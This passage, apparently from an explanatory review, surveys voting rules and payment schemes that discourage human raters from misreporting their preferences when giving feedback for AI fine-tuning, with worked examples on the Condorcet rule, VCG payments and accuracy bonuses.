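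The developer could instead accept a rule under which raters sometimes gain by lying. Brandt and Lederer describe a large class of rules that give each option a score and draw an option with probability proportional to its score. An option's score must not depend on how raters order the others, and it must never fall when a rater moves the option up. If the score stays the same when a rater moves the option past a neighbor, the neighbor's score must normally stay the same too. Every such rule is weakly strategyproof, the weaker standard that the squared-vote rule also meets. One option may have an infinite score, so the class includes the Condorcet rule, which picks the majority winner if there is one and otherwise draws uniformly from all options.

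Lederer is more pessimistic about rules that always pick the majority winner. With four or more options, no such rule can be safe against lying for even one utility scale applied to every ranking. The two results are compatible because a weakly strategyproof rule can reward a lie on some utility scales, as long as it doesn't on all of them.

The Condorcet rule with three options shows how this happens. Suppose three raters have the rankings a > b > c, b > a > c and c > b > a. Option b beats both others, so the first rater gets their second choice, which they value at v on a scale from 0 to 1. If they report a > c > b instead, they create a cycle in which a beats c, c beats b and b beats a. The rule then draws uniformly from the three options, which is worth (1 + v)/3 to the first rater. This is more than v if v is below 1/2. In other cases, a rater can break a cycle to make their second choice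 win, which benefits them if v is above 1/2. The rule can therefore be strategyproof only for raters with v exactly 1/2, and Lederer proves that it is.

Weak strategyproofness gives some protection against organized campaigns, since no single false ballot is sure to help all supporters who share a ranking.

### Paying for honest reports

Payments can remove the incentive to lie without restricting preferences or using a lottery. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme that Sun and colleagues adapt can pick the option with the highest total value, but it must measure value in money. If one rater would pay $100 for answer y and ten others would pay $5 each for z, the scheme picks y and charges the first rater the $50 that the others lose. A developer who wants to give people equal influence may reject this result, even though everyone reports honestly.

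Other schemes pay raters according to their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions output agreement, which in its simplest form pays two raters when their answers match. This works poorly when raters disagree for good reasons. If 60% of raters prefer y, a rater who prefers z matches a random partner about 40% of the time by answering honestly and 60% of the time by lying. Bayesian truth serum, another method in the survey, corrects for this by rewarding answers that are more common than raters predicted.

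Developers can also pay for accuracy on questions with known answers. However, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the necessary payments can become prohibitive as AI suggestions improve, because workers can copy the suggestions. Suppose that checking an answer costs a worker $0.50 of effort and always reveals the truth. If the AI's suggestion is right 90% of the time, checking raises the worker's accuracy by 10 percentage points, so the bonus for a correct answer must be at least $5. If the suggestion is right 99% of the time, the bonus must be at least $50. The paper proposes a payment scheme to solve this, but known answers don't help when the developer wants to learn a rater's own preferences.

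A platform can also reward raters over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) defines a mechanism as truthful if honest workers gain more long-term influence or payment than they would by misreporting. Like Hao and Duan's method, such a mechanism may not deter a rater who wants a particular result.

Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and many people who give feedback have no contract with the developer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a method for this case that doesn't use payments. The method occasionally shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This helps filter out careless feedback, but a user who prefers the weaker model's style loses influence and can regain it by lying.
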